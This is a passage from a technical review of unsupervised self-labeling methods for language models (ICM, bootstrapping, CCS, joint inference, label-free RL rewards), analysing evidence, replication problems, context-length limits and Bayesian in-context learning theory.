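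These results suggest that the labels matter on some tasks, but that a procedure that takes little compute can produce labels nearly as useful as golden ones. The comparison with ICM itself is less certain because the researchers could not rerun ICM reliably. They used the published scores instead, which came from prompts with the stray space.

In a comment on Wen and colleagues' announcement, the mentor of the follow-up experiments reported being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, also replicating ICM, thought consistency mattered much more, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts.

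### Coherence without a search for it

Bootstrapping can increase mutual predictability without computing it. Suppose a dataset contains two claims like the one about electrons, on which truth and popular belief disagree. With a prior of 60 percent on truth, the model labels both correctly without examples, giving each label a probability of 0.59. If one of those labeled claims is then included in the prompt for the other, the weight on truth rises to 97 percent and the second label's probability rises to 0.92.

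The two labels are now easy to predict from each other, though nobody searched for a coherent pair. They agree because the same prior produced both. If that prior were reversed, bootstrapping would make the popular answers equally predictable.

Later rounds use whichever label is most probable given the earlier ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that simple bootstrapping approximates the paper's coherence objective near β = 1, which amounts to ordinary sampling. Bootstrapping's success therefore suggests that developers can get enough coherence on these benchmarks without maximizing it directly. It doesn't show that coherence is unimportant. Measuring the mutual predictability of bootstrapped labels would test this explanation.

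Shrivastava and colleagues found something similar with a probe that looks for labels a simple classifier can predict from one another. It did about as well as CCS. They think both methods end up favoring a boundary with a wide margin between the two groups of activations. On simple datasets, the boundary between true and false claims often has such a margin, so various objectives can find it.

### Labels of equal accuracy

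To test whether models simply tolerate wrong labels, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted labels until they were as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in long prompts. ICM's labels always led to substantially better predictions. This is hard to explain if the model only needs a reminder of the task, because both sets have the same format and the same share of correct labels.

The comparison shows that it matters which labels are wrong, not just how many. It can't show that the search for mutual predictability produced the advantage, because a model's own errors tend to fall on inputs that are hard for it, while random errors fall anywhere.

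Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 60 claims and 0.5 on another 40. If it mislabels half of those 40, its labels are 80 percent accurate. A randomly corrupted set with the same accuracy also has 20 errors, but about 12 of them fall on the first 60 claims. We can compare two hypotheses for each set, that the labels follow truth and that someone chose them by flipping a coin.

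| Set of labels | Errors on the 60 known claims | Errors on the 40 unknown claims | Evidence for truth over coin flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model's own labels | 0 | 20 | +41 nats |
| Randomly corrupted labels | 12 | 8 | −14 nats |

A Bayesian model should learn the task from the first set and treat the second as noise. But the first set required no search, because the model labeled each claim separately. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of what is correct. To isolate the effect of the search, researchers could compare ICM's labels with bootstrapped labels of the same accuracy, or move the errors only between claims that are equally difficult for the model.

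Mahbub and colleagues ran a similar comparison with six models on four datasets about the opinions and preferences of different groups. They randomly changed ICM's labels while keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. ICM's original labels did better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exception involved a 7-billion-parameter model that performed near chance in every condition.

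The size of the advantage is less clear. For survey questions in 13 countries, the main text gives a gap of about eight points and concludes that accurate but incoherent labels carry almost no useful signal. The appendix gives a smaller gap, with these accuracies for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 63.9% |
| Random labels | 61.4% |
| Incoherent labels, as accurate as ICM's | 67.0% |
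| ICM labels | 71.7% |

By these figures, the incoherent labels provided about 40 percent of ICM's gain. Random labels were again worse than no examples. For these predictions, Mahbub and colleagues used the model's instruction-tuned version, which probably understood the question without a reminder.

### How much did the TruthfulQA leak contribute?

Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may have come from golden labels leaking through the consistency check. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this check to make their results comparable, so their TruthfulQA scores for methods that enforce consistency have the same problem.

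The leak probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency check, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. Bootstrapping also improved accuracy without the check. Enforcing the leaky check on guesses made without examples was not enough to match golden labels, even after fine-tuning.

### Trouble with replication

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then collapsed to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65 percent, then gradually fell to about 60 percent. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and others who had tried to run ICM described similar problems.

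Stopping the search at its peak would have given much better labels, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Accuracy on Alpaca collapsed to 46 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few labels. The search probably didn't switch to the reversed rule, since that would have lowered accuracy to around 25 percent. It may have moved to a rule unrelated to helpfulness, or the code may have had a fault. The score U could help distinguish these possibilities. If U kept rising while accuracy fell, the objective itself favored the wrong labels. If U fell too, the search was failing to maximize it.

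Other teams have had more success. Mahbub and colleagues used the same main settings but ran each search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring labels. This may have discarded runs that collapsed, if the collapsed labels scored lower.

### Moral judgments and national opinions

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions using the base models of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). They sampled 2,024 yes-or-no judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral views, and 1,024 examples from each of four categories in ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios.

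Without examples, the smaller Llama model scored only slightly above chance on Norm Bank, and the larger one scored about 75 percent. ICM's labels there were at least 81 percent accurate. On ETHICS, Mistral improved from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality, and the smaller Llama model improved from about 58 to 80 percent on questions of duty and justice. Judging which outcome is more pleasant was harder, and Mistral improved from 49 to 60 percent and the larger Llama model from 76 to 82 percent.

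For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results on Norm Bank than fine-tuning on human labels. ICM's labels matched human labels on most ETHICS tasks.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have considerable moral reasoning ability that ICM can bring out. Their experiments support this but don't show that coherent labels caused the gains, because the experiments include neither randomly labeled examples nor bootstrapping. A few randomly labeled examples might have helped here, as they did on the math task. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried prompts with many human-labeled examples, which helped only marginally, but they tested these on chat models instead of base models.

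Mahbub and colleagues provide better evidence that individual labels can redirect the search. For each of the three countries where ICM had done worst, they added four human labels and reran it. Labeling the questions on which ICM was least confident gave 70 percent test accuracy for Nigeria, compared with 42 percent for labeling random questions. The gap was 15 points for Britain and 7 for Indonesia. The first explanation predicts such a gap, since a label the model already expects adds little evidence. But the sample is small, and the researchers saw no significant effect in the other countries.

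### Larger training sets

ICM's close match with golden labels may also depend on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the sets from the original 2,000 or so examples to about 30,000 for the math task and Alpaca, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 points. The simple self-labeling methods mostly did not improve, and some collapsed to 50–55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

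Those collapses occurred when the model kept writing new labels during training, so its mistakes could affect later labels. Fixing one set of labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the larger set still gave no improvement over the smaller one. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that a model learns something new from thousands of golden labels, whereas self-written labels mainly bring out what it has already learned.

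Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, show a similar limit. Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet using a variant of ICM for long inputs. A model trained on 5,000 self-labeled pairs of answers was 6 percent better on average than one trained on 512 human-labeled pairs, but a model trained on 5,000 human-labeled pairs did better still. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult test sets, one of chat answers and one of math, where it reached 66 percent accuracy and most of the others stayed near chance.

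## How does context length limit self-labeling?

ICM scores each label against all the others in a single prompt, so the labeled set must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Even a set that fits may be too large in practice, because models can use examples less effectively as a prompt gets longer, and the computation needed to score a set grows much faster than the set.

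### How many labels fit

Wen and colleagues note that one example from the data used to train a commercial assistant can take thousands of tokens. At 4,000 tokens each, 50 examples fill a window of 200,000 tokens. Suppose experts labeled them, and truth and popular belief disagree on 5 percent of the inputs, as in the earlier worked example. Each label adds 0.088 nats to the log odds of truth on average, so 50 labels add 4.4 nats. Overcoming prior odds of 100 to 1 against truth takes 4.6 nats, so the model still gives popular belief slightly more weight than truth when the window is full.

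The table repeats the calculation for other cases, again with 10 percent label noise and prior odds of 100 to 1 against truth.

| Window (tokens) | Tokens per example | Inputs on which the tasks disagree | Labels that fit | Evidence (nats) | Weight on truth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 50 | 4.4 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 250 | 22.0 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 250 | 4.4 | 45% |
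| 200,000 | 500 | 1% | 400 | 7.0 | 92% |

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents learn from their environment, ran Claude Opus 4.8 with a million-token context window. That window is large enough if the tasks disagree on 5 percent of long inputs, but not if they disagree on 1 percent. Even the 5 percent case is optimistic, because it counts every label equally, and Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples add less evidence. Suppose evidence grows with the square root of the number of labels. If 53 labels are still enough to reach even odds, as in the worked example, reaching 99 to 1 takes about 210 labels, or 840,000 tokens. If instead only the first label adds the full 0.088 nats, reaching 99 to 1 takes about 11,000 labels, or 44 million tokens.

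Many more examples fit in the context window when the inputs are short. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used question-classification examples that averaged 23 tokens, including the label, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. A 200,000-token window holds about 8,700 examples of that length, so it hardly limits a method that labels one-line claims like the one about electrons.

The ICM benchmarks fall in between. Wen and colleagues could fit 160 Alpaca examples in a prompt, which would supply 14 nats at the rate in the worked example. But they trained on 2,048, too many for ICM to score together. The search presumably worked in batches, as it did when Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 256 examples at a time. If so, the score didn't connect one batch to another, and the search could have labeled two batches according to different tasks.

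Longer reasoning cannot replace the missing labels. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes a model that refines its answer over many steps. When the prompt has too few examples, the refinement converges but the error never reaches zero, because the prompt lacks some of the information the prediction requires.

### What more examples add

In theory, how fast error falls depends on what the model still has to learn. Wakayama and Suzuki proved that the error from choosing among known types of task shrinks exponentially. Learning the details of a task is slower. The bound in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) falls in inverse proportion to the length of the sequence, so halving the bound takes a sequence twice as long. Shi and colleagues' bound covers a broad class of nonlinear functions. Once pretraining has included enough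 tasks, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples.

Truth and popular belief are probably both known tasks, so the exponential rate applies. But the exponent is small when the two tasks rarely disagree.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned Bayes' rule into a formula for the whole learning curve. In its simplest form, with one task that generates the examples and one alternative, the probability of the next example after *n* examples is

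(ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn))

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the two tasks, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each task. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The log odds rise by K × ln(P₊/P₋) per example, a constant evidence rate like the one in the worked example.

When fitted to the first 5 percent of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9 percent on small models trained on the synthetic GINC data. The best of three formulas not based on Bayes' rule had an average error of 6.2 percent. K tended to be higher for longer examples, which carry more information. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas fitted about equally well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

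They also found that many models got worse near the end of their context window, so they discarded the last 10 percent of the data. In a separate comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed the same decline. ICM used that model for its math task, so the usable window for that task may be smaller than the nominal one.

The largest measured gains come from tasks with many possible labels. Bertsch and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model adapted to read 80,000 tokens, and its accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets as the number of examples increased from 10 to 1,000. But those datasets had 6 to 151 categories, and ten examples cannot cover 151 categories, though they can cover both labels in a True or False task. Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, leveled off early on the dataset with 151 categories, and part of their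 gain came from producing fewer invalid labels.

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues also found substantial gains from hundreds of examples, according to *AdapShot* (2026). However, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that the longest prompt does not always work best.

### Looking up examples or inferring a task

More examples can raise accuracy without helping a model identify the task. Bertsch and colleagues restricted a model's attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples and a block at the start of the prompt, while the test question could still draw on all of them. On a dataset of banking questions, blocks of 50 examples gave 95 percent of the performance with full attention. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because the model can find examples similar to the test question, not because it learns a better general rule.

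If self-labeling prompts work the same way, a label could be easy to predict just because a similar input has the same label. Mutual predictability would then reward a set in which similar inputs get similar labels, even if no single task explains all the labels.

*AdapShot* describes a 2025 experiment in which Zou and colleagues found that models could handle 64,000 tokens on tasks that required only the examples similar to the query, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks that required all the examples. Distinguishing truth from popular belief is probably closer to the second kind of task, because few of the labels are informative, and those few may be about subjects unrelated to the claim the model has to label.

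The effect of adding examples is also less predictable on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that classification improves steadily with more examples. But when the prompt was filled with worked solutions to math problems, ordinary instruction-tuned models became erratic and often got worse, while models trained to reason before answering improved. Qwen3 14B went from 66 percent accuracy with 16 worked geometry problems to 73 percent with 128, but scored only 66 percent with 128 when its reasoning was turned off. ICM also labels without reasoning first, so it may gain less from a long prompt on hard problems.

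Worked solutions also use up the context window quickly. In Chung and colleagues' data, a worked solution could be about 30 times as long as a banking question with its label.

The order of examples matters less in long classification prompts than in short ones. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. But on reasoning tasks, Chung and colleagues found that results varied more between orders as they added examples. Even in classification, grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 examples. A self-labeling prompt should therefore mix its labels thoroughly.

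### Competition inside a long prompt

Length by itself may do little harm. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested whether five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters could find one piece of information in a long prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did no worse when 32,000 tokens of neutral text surrounded the information. Models did worse when the surrounding text had the same format as the information they needed. The share of attention that a model gave to the needed information explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in its prediction loss, while length explained 2 to 8 percent.

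Every example in a self-labeling prompt has the same format. This does less harm when the other examples are also evidence about the task. But if truth and popular belief disagree on 5 percent of inputs, the labels on the other 95 percent don't help the model determine which one applies, and they compete for attention with the labels that do.

Larger models also lose accuracy in long prompts, though the newest ones may lose less. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds a median accuracy drop of 10.4 points. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), removing irrelevant text until a quarter of the prompt remained raised a small Claude Haiku model's score on one long-context test from 0.196 to 0.279. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 were already at the ceiling on that test, so their scores could not improve. Both papers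 test whether models can find or use facts in a text, which is easier to check than whether they have inferred the right task.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tests something closer to a self-labeling prompt because it varies the examples themselves. Replacing random examples with longer ones retrieved from the training set lowered accuracy from 68.1 to 26.5 percent. Using fewer retrieved examples, so that the prompt was as short as it had been with random ones, restored accuracy to about 68 percent.

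### The cost of scoring

Because ICM rescores the whole set for every label it considers, building a set of *n* labels takes at least 1 + 2 + … + *n* runs of the model, or about *n*²/2. For 256 labels, that is about 33,000 runs, even if the search accepts every label on the first attempt.

The prompts also get longer as the set grows. Over all those runs, the model reads about *n*³/3 examples, or 5.6 million for 256 labels. Doubling the set multiplies this total by eight. Reusing computations for the unchanged parts of prompts saves some work, but the total still grows much faster than the set. *The Efficiency Frontier* (2026) adds that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of prompt length, while accuracy often improves less than proportionally.

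Bootstrapping needs only one run per input in each round, with a fixed number of examples in the prompt, so its cost grows linearly with the number of inputs. Shrivastava and colleagues compared running times with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Inputs labeled | Time |
|---|---:|---|
| ICM, on four H200 graphics processors | 256 | Hours |
| Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt | 1,000 | About 40 minutes |
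| Bootstrapping with up to 32 examples in the prompt | Not stated | A few minutes |

Going by the number of runs alone, ICM would take about 15 times as long for 1,000 inputs as for 256.

This quadratic growth comes from ICM's acceptance rule, which requires the score of the whole set at every step. The Gibbs sampler in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* avoids this growth by redrawing one label at a time without scoring the whole set. It needs only one run per draw, although each run still reads all the other labels if the sampler uses the full set.

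### Replacing the prompt with fine-tuning

To avoid the context window, Wen and colleagues developed a variant of ICM that learns from the other labels through fine-tuning instead of a prompt. It divides the data into groups called folds and works as follows:

1. Label every input with the pretrained model, using no examples. Where labels contradict each other, keep the most confident one and change the rest to match.
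2. Divide the inputs randomly into folds, keeping inputs that share a logical constraint together.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other folds. Use that copy to relabel the fold it was not trained on.
4. Resolve contradictions as before, merge the folds and fine-tune the model on the complete set. Return to step 2.

Keeping related inputs in the same fold prevents a shortcut. If "A is better than B" were in the training data and "B is better than A" were in the held-out fold, the model could deduce the second label from the first without learning what makes an answer better.

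Computing mutual predictability exactly would require holding out one label at a time, so 5,000 labels would require fine-tuning 5,000 models. With ten folds, the published algorithm needs only ten fine-tuned copies per round, plus the model trained on the complete set. (In the accompanying text, the number of runs is the number of inputs divided by the number of folds, which would be 500 here and does not match the algorithm.) The copies can train in parallel, and the examples don't have to fit in one prompt.

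Besides using fine-tuning, the variant differs from ICM in that it never calculates the score U and has no rule for rejecting a new set of labels, so it resembles bootstrapping more than the original search. It also starts from the model's own guesses for every input, which often left the original search stuck in a poor labeling. As the algorithm is written, each new round starts from the model that step 4 trained on the complete set. From the second round on, each copy has therefore already been trained on earlier labels for the fold it is about to relabel, which could make mistakes harder to correct.

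### A reward model and an assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues used this variant to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Increasing the number of pairs from 512 to 5,000 raised average accuracy from 63 to 69 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 74 to 79 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Self-labeling can therefore benefit from more data than a prompt could hold, at least in this range. Shrivastava and colleagues saw little benefit from larger sets, but they started from about 2,000 examples and used simpler methods.

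With 5,000 pairs, self-written labels did slightly better than human labels for Haiku but not for Sonnet. Wen and colleagues attribute the Sonnet result to the limits of what a model already knows, which good human labels can exceed on tasks such as math.

They then trained two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants by reinforcement learning, one with the self-labeled reward model and the other with a reward model trained on human labels. Each assistant trained on 250,000 episodes of math, coding and instruction following. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, of the quality Anthropic uses in production, then scored their responses. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the self-labeled one scored higher on chat and safety and the human-labeled one on math and coding.

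This is the strongest evidence that self-labeling works beyond small benchmarks, but it has two gaps. The scores come from another reward model, which may share preferences with the ones under test. The experiment also had no assistant trained on the initial guesses from step 1, so it does not show how much the repeated relabeling contributed.

The assistant trained with self-written labels also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. This could mean that its reward model gave a clearer signal, or that its reward was easier to earn.

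### Does fine-tuning infer tasks the same way?

Like the original, the fine-tuning variant relies on a model's ability to infer a task from most of the labels and apply it to the rest. In-context learning theory supports this for prompts, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights and may generalize differently.

Some researchers have argued that in-context learning and fine-tuning are nearly the same process. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews work by Dai and colleagues that described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. In later studies, Deutch and colleagues found problems with the original measurements and only a weak correlation between the two processes, and Shen and colleagues found that they respond differently to the order of examples.

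Experiments on small models suggest that light fine-tuning can at least act like evidence about the task. Arora and colleagues trained models on the five concepts in GINC, then fine-tuned them on examples of one. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the models' priors over the concepts but not what they had learned about each concept. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted.

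Other experiments show clear differences between learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in a prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, the names of some fictional celebrities always came before their descriptions. Asked for the name given the description, the fine-tuned model was almost never right, while the model with the facts in its prompt was nearly perfect. The gap was smaller on other datasets. It mostly closed when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in a prompt and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

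For self-labeling, this suggests that fine-tuning may miss relationships between labels that the model would detect in a prompt. The evidence is indirect, because learning new facts differs from learning which rule someone used to label familiar claims.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested rules instead of facts. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars and showed up to 1,024 of them to 18 open models, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. They checked whether the models gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same grammar, and the two methods did equally well on strings from other grammars. When the models had only partly learned a grammar, both methods led them to give similar probabilities to the same strings, but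 these probabilities diverged with more examples.

If this carries over to labels, the two versions of ICM could prefer different labelings of the same data, especially in large sets. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* allows for this difference by treating in-context learning and fine-tuning as separate "learning systems", each with its own definition of coherence. None of these experiments tested whether a fine-tuned model and a prompted one would choose the same task when two meaningful tasks fit the labels.

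### When more room favors the wrong task

More labels help only if they favor the intended task. Suppose a model leans slightly toward popular belief and labels 5,000 inputs without examples, as in step 1 of the fine-tuning variant. Truth and popular belief disagree on 250 of them (5 percent), and the model gives the popular answer every time. If it then learned from its labels as if they were expert labels with 10 percent noise, those 250 would supply about 550 nats of evidence against truth, and relabeling the folds would reinforce the error.

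A larger window can reverse a correct result. In the earlier toy model, labeling by popular belief became more coherent than labeling by truth beyond about 85 labels. At 4,000 tokens per example, a 200,000-token window holds 50 labels, and labeling by truth is more coherent by about 1.9 nats. A million-token window holds 250 labels, and labeling by popular belief is more coherent by about 8.9 nats. Constant labels gain from larger sets in the same way unless a constraint excludes them. The conjecture that coherence can work without checked labels also depends on choosing the right number of inputs, which may be smaller than the number that fits in the window.

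## Do the same predictions hold for other self-labeling objectives?

In ICM's score, changing one label changes how well the model can predict the others, and the predictions about ICM depend on this property. Labels can't act as evidence about a shared task without it, and many self-labeling objectives lack it because they score each example separately.

Two claims are enough to show the difference. For the electron claim, True has a probability of 0.95 under truth and 0.05 under popular belief. The second claim is also true but unpopular, and the model is unsure whether it is true, so True has a probability of 0.55 under truth and 0.05 under popular belief.

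| Prior on truth | Best labels when chosen separately | Best labels when chosen together |
|---:|---|---|
| 60% | True, False | False, False |
| 70% | True, False | True, True |

The electron label follows truth and the other label follows popular belief when they are chosen separately, but both follow the same task when they are chosen together. With a 70 percent prior on truth, that task is truth, and both labels are correct. With a 60 percent prior, the task is popular belief, which the model can apply more confidently, and the electron claim is labeled incorrectly.

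| Objective | Do other labels affect a label's score? | Link between examples |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Yes | Labels in the prompt |
| Joint inference | Yes | Labels in the prompt |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | No | One probe for all claims |
| Majority vote, entropy and self-certainty rewards | No | One set of model weights for all questions |

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues write each claim twice, once marked True and once marked False, and record the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average activation of all the versions with the same mark, so that the probe doesn't just learn to tell the two words apart. The probe is a linear function that turns activations into a probability, p⁺ for the version marked True and p⁻ for the version marked False. Training minimizes the average over all claims of

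[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of giving both versions 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate. Prompting without examples was 67.2 percent accurate when adjusted to give both answers equally often, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence that CCS is robust to them comes from a single case.

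### Why the loss cannot single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that every way of labeling the claims, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them for 1,000 claims, can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property, such as whether most people believe a claim, we can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every claim that has the property, and the reverse for every claim that lacks it. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.

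Another theorem covers probes that are less than certain, using a corrected second term that measures how close either probability comes to 0 or 1. Suppose a probe gives a claim p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, for a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the label but leaves the loss the same. Doing this to any subset of the claims also leaves the loss unchanged. Under mutual predictability, by contrast, reversing one label usually lowers the score, because the other labels no longer predict it.

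The theorems allow a probe to treat every claim individually, which, as the paper acknowledges, a linear probe cannot do on a large set. The result shows that the loss alone gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth, and that what it finds depends on the form of the probe, the prompt and the training procedure.

Subtracting the averages forces a linear probe's mean score, before it becomes a probability, to be the same for versions marked True and versions marked False. The probe therefore cannot, for example, label every claim True, because that would require a higher mean for the versions marked True. This protects CCS from the constant labels that threaten ICM.

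### Probes that found something else

In one experiment, the researchers ended half of their movie-review prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This test is ambiguous, like the professor's remark in the later stress tests, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies.

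An experiment on text topics is closer to the contrast between truth and popular belief. The prompt showed Alice naming topics correctly, except that she avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. Half of the texts to be labeled were about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The probes did well on the other topics, where Alice's answers were correct. Other label-free methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

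The paper also reports that CCS did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt said to read questions literally and avoid common myths. It treats this wording as irrelevant because it doesn't change which answers are true. On the Bayesian account, the wording is relevant because it makes labeling by truth more likely to be the intended task than labeling by popular belief.

PCA, which ignores consistency under negation, made similar predictions to CCS. This suggests that the consistency term has little effect and that both methods find whichever difference is most prominent after the averages are subtracted. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS relies on the implicit assumption that this difference represents knowledge.

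Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to switch between two rules, answering correctly when the prompt named Alice and making systematic errors when it named Bob. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's errors and the correct answers a probe could recover on Bob's hard questions. A CCS probe trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 54 percent. One trained on both Alice's and Bob's questions recovered only 15 percent, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose its direction. The best probe trained on correct labels recovered 75 percent.

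ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points in the comparison by Wen and colleagues. This doesn't show that mutual predictability caused the gap, because they fine-tuned a model on ICM's labels but only fitted a linear probe for CCS, and the TruthfulQA result includes the leak.

The predicted tie between a labeling and its reverse holds exactly for CCS. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could break it in principle. Joining a true claim and a false one with "and" gives a false claim, so the group that contains the conjunction must be the false one. The prediction that a prominent rival can beat the intended task also holds, but because of the activations rather than what the labels imply about one another. The context window doesn't limit how many claims CCS can use, since the model reads them one at a time. None of these experiments varied how often two tasks disagree, so the effect of the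 evidence rate on CCS is untested.

### Joint inference over many inputs

The method of Gadetsky and colleagues is much closer to ICM. They call it joint inference, and it looks for the labels that maximize

average over random sequences of (1/N) × Σₙ log P(yₙ | xₙ, labeled examples 1 to n − 1)

This is coherence per label, measured on sequences of N inputs. At N = 1 there are no other labels to learn from, so the objective reduces to prompting without examples.

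The researchers optimize it in two ways. The fine-tuning version, described earlier, has a bonus for balanced answers and scores 16 inputs at a time. The prompting version is nearly the same as bootstrapping, with five rounds of relabeling.

| Task and model | Version | No examples | Self-written labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 60.1% | 83.1% | 90.1% |
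| 13 language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 60.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Solving GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 42.5% | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| Solving GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Prompting | 52.2% | 91.4% | 89.9% |

The 39-point gain with Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence for task inference. A math problem leaves little doubt about what the task is, so the examples may mainly have shown the model how to present its answer. The researchers also removed badly formatted responses by hand before using the rest as examples, and they did not try random labels.

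The results from varying N are better evidence, because accuracy rose with N on both text and image classification, as it should if labels inform one another. The method also depends on in-context learning in the way the theory predicts. On movie-review sentiment, golden examples raised the accuracy of the small model Phi 1.5 from 58.5 to 83.5 percent, and self-labeled examples raised it to 84.7 percent. On the same task, golden examples lowered the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 68.6 to 61.0 percent, and self-labeled examples lowered it to 54.3 percent.

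But the fine-tuning version reached 90.5 percent on sentiment with the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model as both labeler and scorer, even though that model made poor use of examples in a prompt. The bonus for balanced answers may explain much of this accuracy by correcting a bias toward one answer. It could only help here, because the researchers had balanced the correct labels in their language datasets.

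The results for joint inference therefore support the predictions about constant labels and, with that exception, about the need for in-context learning. Gadetsky and colleagues did not test joint inference on data with a salient rival task. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting, which drifted toward political leaning. The prompting version of joint inference is so similar that it would probably drift in the same way.

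### Rewards that score each question alone

Researchers who train models to reason often replace correct answers with a reward computed from the model's own output. *TTRL* (2025) uses a majority vote: the model answers a question many times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Other rewards measure confidence directly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards on a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally checks answers against known solutions.)

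| Reward | Score of a response | Effect of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token distribution | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of its tokens | Repetitive text |
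| Probability | Product of its tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

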